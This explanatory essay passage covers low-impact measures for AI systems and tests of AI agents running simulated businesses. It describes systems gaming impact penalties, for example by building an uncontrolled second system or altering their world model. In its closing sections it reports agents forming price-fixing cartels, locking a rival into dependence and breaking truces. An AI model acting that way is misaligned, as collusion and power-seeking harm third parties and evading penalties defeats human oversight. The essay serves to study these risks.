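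They would describe the world by millions or billions of broad variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is a complete list of values for these variables, X means that someone switched the AI system on, and ¬X means that nobody did, then one possible measure is

R = the largest value of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)| over all possible lists V

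An accidental change to the weather barely changes these probabilities, just as, in Lorenz's view, tiny disturbances do not make tornadoes more or less frequent. Deliberately causing a hurricane would change them. Armstrong and Levinstein note that a system's inability to predict chaotic effects is an advantage here because it helps separate accidents from deliberate changes.

This formula has a serious weakness, however. If a million descriptions of the world are equally likely without the AI system, and a million entirely different ones are equally likely with it, R is only one in a million, even though the system has changed everything. Adding up the differences over all the descriptions would reveal the change. Armstrong and Levinstein say softer versions of the formula could also work, and they propose other tests. One measures how much evidence from the distant future an ideal observer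 would need to tell whether anyone had switched the system on.

One concern raised on Arbital is that counting only foreseeable effects would let a system release poison as long as it did not know who would be hurt. Measuring broad variables, such as the number of deaths, partly addresses this, because the system could predict that number without knowing who would die. But a system that never checked whether a chemical was poisonous might predict no deaths. In their review *Low-impact agency* (2023), Naiff and Goel also favour counting predictable effects, and warn that a system could lower its penalty by altering its model of the world.

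They compare three choices of what to measure the effects against, each with its own fault:

- **The world as it was at the start.** The system has a reason to stop everyone else from changing anything.
- **The world if the system had never acted.** The system may try to cancel the results of its own work. Arbital's example is a system that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate constant.
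- **The world if the system stops acting now.** A self-driving car that does nothing on a bend will crash, so this is a poor standard of harmlessness.

Later proposals measure what a system becomes able to do. *Attainable utility preservation*, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced, gives the system a set of other goals and calculates how well it could achieve each one after acting, and after doing nothing. If Qᵢ is its expected success at goal i, the penalty is

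(sum of |Qᵢ after acting − Qᵢ after doing nothing|) / (sum of Qᵢ after doing nothing)

A penalty for changing what the system can achieve should still work when small actions alter the weather. Swatting a fly changes which storms occur next year but hardly changes what the system can achieve on average. Buying a power company makes many goals easier to achieve, so it incurs a penalty. This discourages the stockpiling of resources that a long horizon can encourage. However, Naiff and Goel describe how the system could avoid the penalty by building a second system that it does not control, whose powers would not count as its own.

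A related proposal penalises the system for making other states of the world harder to reach. If those states are exact, chaos causes the same problem as before, because no later action is likely to restore every molecule of air to where it would have been. So this method also needs broad descriptions of states, which somebody has to choose. Naiff and Goel repeat a warning that a system might give more weight to slightly shifting the planets over a billion years than to killing everyone, because planets contain far more mass. Chaos makes the Earth's position unpredictable long before then, but even if the system ignored unpredictable shifts, mass would still not be a good measure of what people value.

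### A cash balance next week, next year and in twenty years

A firm's cash balance shows how much depends on the kind of goal. Suppose that the firm has $1 million, that its weekly income and spending are equal on average, and that the difference between them typically varies by $50,000, independently from week to week. If nobody intervenes, the typical change in the balance after n weeks is

$50,000 × √n

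If nobody corrects it, the balance is typically off by $50,000 after a week, about $360,000 after a year and $1.6 million after twenty years. An AI treasurer that must hold about $1 million on a target date can correct the balance every Friday by borrowing any shortfall or investing any surplus. The typical error on that date is then only the last week's $50,000, whether the date is next week or in 2046.

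| Target date | Have about $1 million | Have as much as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Next week | Check invoices and wages, and arrange an overdraft | Chase debts, delay payments and sell stock cheaply |
| Next year | Update sales forecasts and adjust borrowing | Cut research, raise prices and take customers from rivals |
| In twenty years | Keep the firm solvent and able to borrow, then adjust near the date | Invest, buy suppliers and rivals, and seek favourable laws |

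The twenty-year version of the fixed goal adds some work. The firm has to survive, so somebody must notice when its products go out of date and lenders lose confidence. But the treasurer can deal with most of this as it happens and has no reason to keep expanding once the firm is secure.

A treasurer that wants as much cash as possible never reaches that point. A longer horizon makes more investments worthwhile, because they have time to pay for themselves. A machine that costs $1 million, earns $150,000 a year and has no resale value has lost $850,000 after one year but made $2 million after twenty, even before interest. The same calculation applies to buying a competitor or changing a law, so a long-range maximiser has reason to influence much more of the world.

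A short horizon can still be dangerous. A system whose goal is to have the most cash by next Friday could withhold wages or borrow everything that banks will lend, and a sufficiently capable one could steal from other firms. It has less time to build influence, but its goal gives it no reason to limit the damage that follows after Friday.

A fixed target can also turn into a maximising goal if the system tries to make success as certain as possible. Arbital uses the example of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broomsticks keep multiplying and overfilling a cauldron, perhaps to be as sure as possible that it is full. A treasurer with a target of $1 million might go on collecting reserves forever if it could always raise its chance of having the money, for example from 99.9% to 99.99%. The fixed target keeps the treasurer's footprint small only if the treasurer accepts some risk and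 stops.

### Year-long businesses run by AI agents

Researchers now test AI agents on simulated businesses that run for months or years. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) puts eight competing firms in one market for 500 simulated days. Each firm starts with $500,000 and can revise its prices, stock and spending every seven days. In the main evaluation, GPT-6 Astra ended on average about $117,000 ahead and GPT-5.6 Sol about $98,000 ahead, while most of the other agents lost money.

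Yan and colleagues reran one set of markets twice with the same economic conditions. The ranking based on the average of all three runs matched the main ranking, but agents swapped places within individual runs, and one agent's average result changed from profit to loss. An agent's identity therefore predicted its long-run performance better than a single outcome, much as a climate model predicts averages better than individual storms.

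They also measured each AI agent's side effects by replacing it with a firm that followed fixed rules. Astra and Sol had the same goal and horizon, but on average across three markets, Astra's presence improved its seven rivals' combined results by about $350,000, while Sol's worsened them by about $221,000. Effects on particular rivals were much less consistent. Only four of the 56 effects of one agent on another were larger on average than their typical variation between runs.

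*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) removed almost all randomness from the business itself. Eighteen models each ran online shops through the same year five times, starting with ¥100,000 each time. Customers and suppliers followed fixed rules, and only the wording of suppliers' messages could vary. Qwen3.7-Max still finished with anything from ¥6,290 to ¥358,790. Two of GPT-5.5's five businesses went bankrupt on day 17, before receiving any revenue, while the other three must have averaged more than ¥1 million.

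Fan and colleagues attribute these differences to the agents' decisions, many of which were plainly bad. A business went bankrupt after ten consecutive mornings with an overdrawn bank account. On 66 of the 177 overdrawn mornings across all the runs, the shop had enough money in its online wallet to cover the shortfall, but the agent had not transferred it. Sixteen of the 18 models also paid more for repeat orders than they would have under a random shuffle of their past prices. The Decoder reports a similar pattern from an earlier test, Vending-Bench, in which an agent running a vending machine would wrongly believe that a delivery had arrived, then get stuck in a loop or give up.

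These errors do not rule out amplification. Under the bankruptcy rule, a small mistake such as a forgotten transfer can end the whole business. The agent can also amplify a small difference if one odd phrase leads it to choose another supplier and it then builds its plans around that choice. Because Fan and colleagues' market is almost deterministic, a twin experiment could test whether the market or the agent amplifies small differences. A researcher could copy a business on day 100, change one small order in the copy, and then repeat all the agent's later actions exactly. Any growing gap between the two businesses would come from the market. If the gap grew only when the agent could choose new actions, the agent would be amplifying the difference.

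Luck and mistakes are harder to separate in other tests. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) puts agents in charge of a lending company's finances for 132 simulated months, but random conditions differ between trials, so both contribute to the spread in results. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), most leading models struggled to keep a start-up out of bankruptcy for 500 days. The strongest wrote programs to forecast future cash under different scenarios, which suggests that better planning could still improve results substantially over that period.

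The E-Commerce Bench results are also relevant to the cash example. The three models that always kept more than ¥15,000 in the bank finished sixth, tenth and eleventh. The two that earned the most had the smallest average reserves of the 14 models that never went bankrupt. Even with a year-long goal, 72% of the agents' actions were routine work (shipping, publishing stock, withdrawing revenue and moving to the next day), and only 6% were conversations with suppliers.

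Competition for the largest balance has led agents to seek influence over others. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a vending test that scores agents on the money they hold after one simulated year. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that, in a related test with rival machines, Claude Fable 5 planned to control a competitor's prices by becoming its supplier, "locking him into a dependent relationship". In the company's other simulations, the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

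TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals and paid $8.54 in refunds across six runs. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won, so winning did not require the misconduct. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) adds that Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

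A one-year horizon was evidently long enough for agents to try to control their competitors. But these tests reward the largest balance and keep the horizon fixed, so they can't show whether a more distant goal would make this behaviour more common. Researchers could have the same model run the same business for 30 days and for several years, testing each length with both a fixed cash target and instructions to earn as much as possible. They could then count how many rivals, suppliers and customers the model watched or tried to influence each week.
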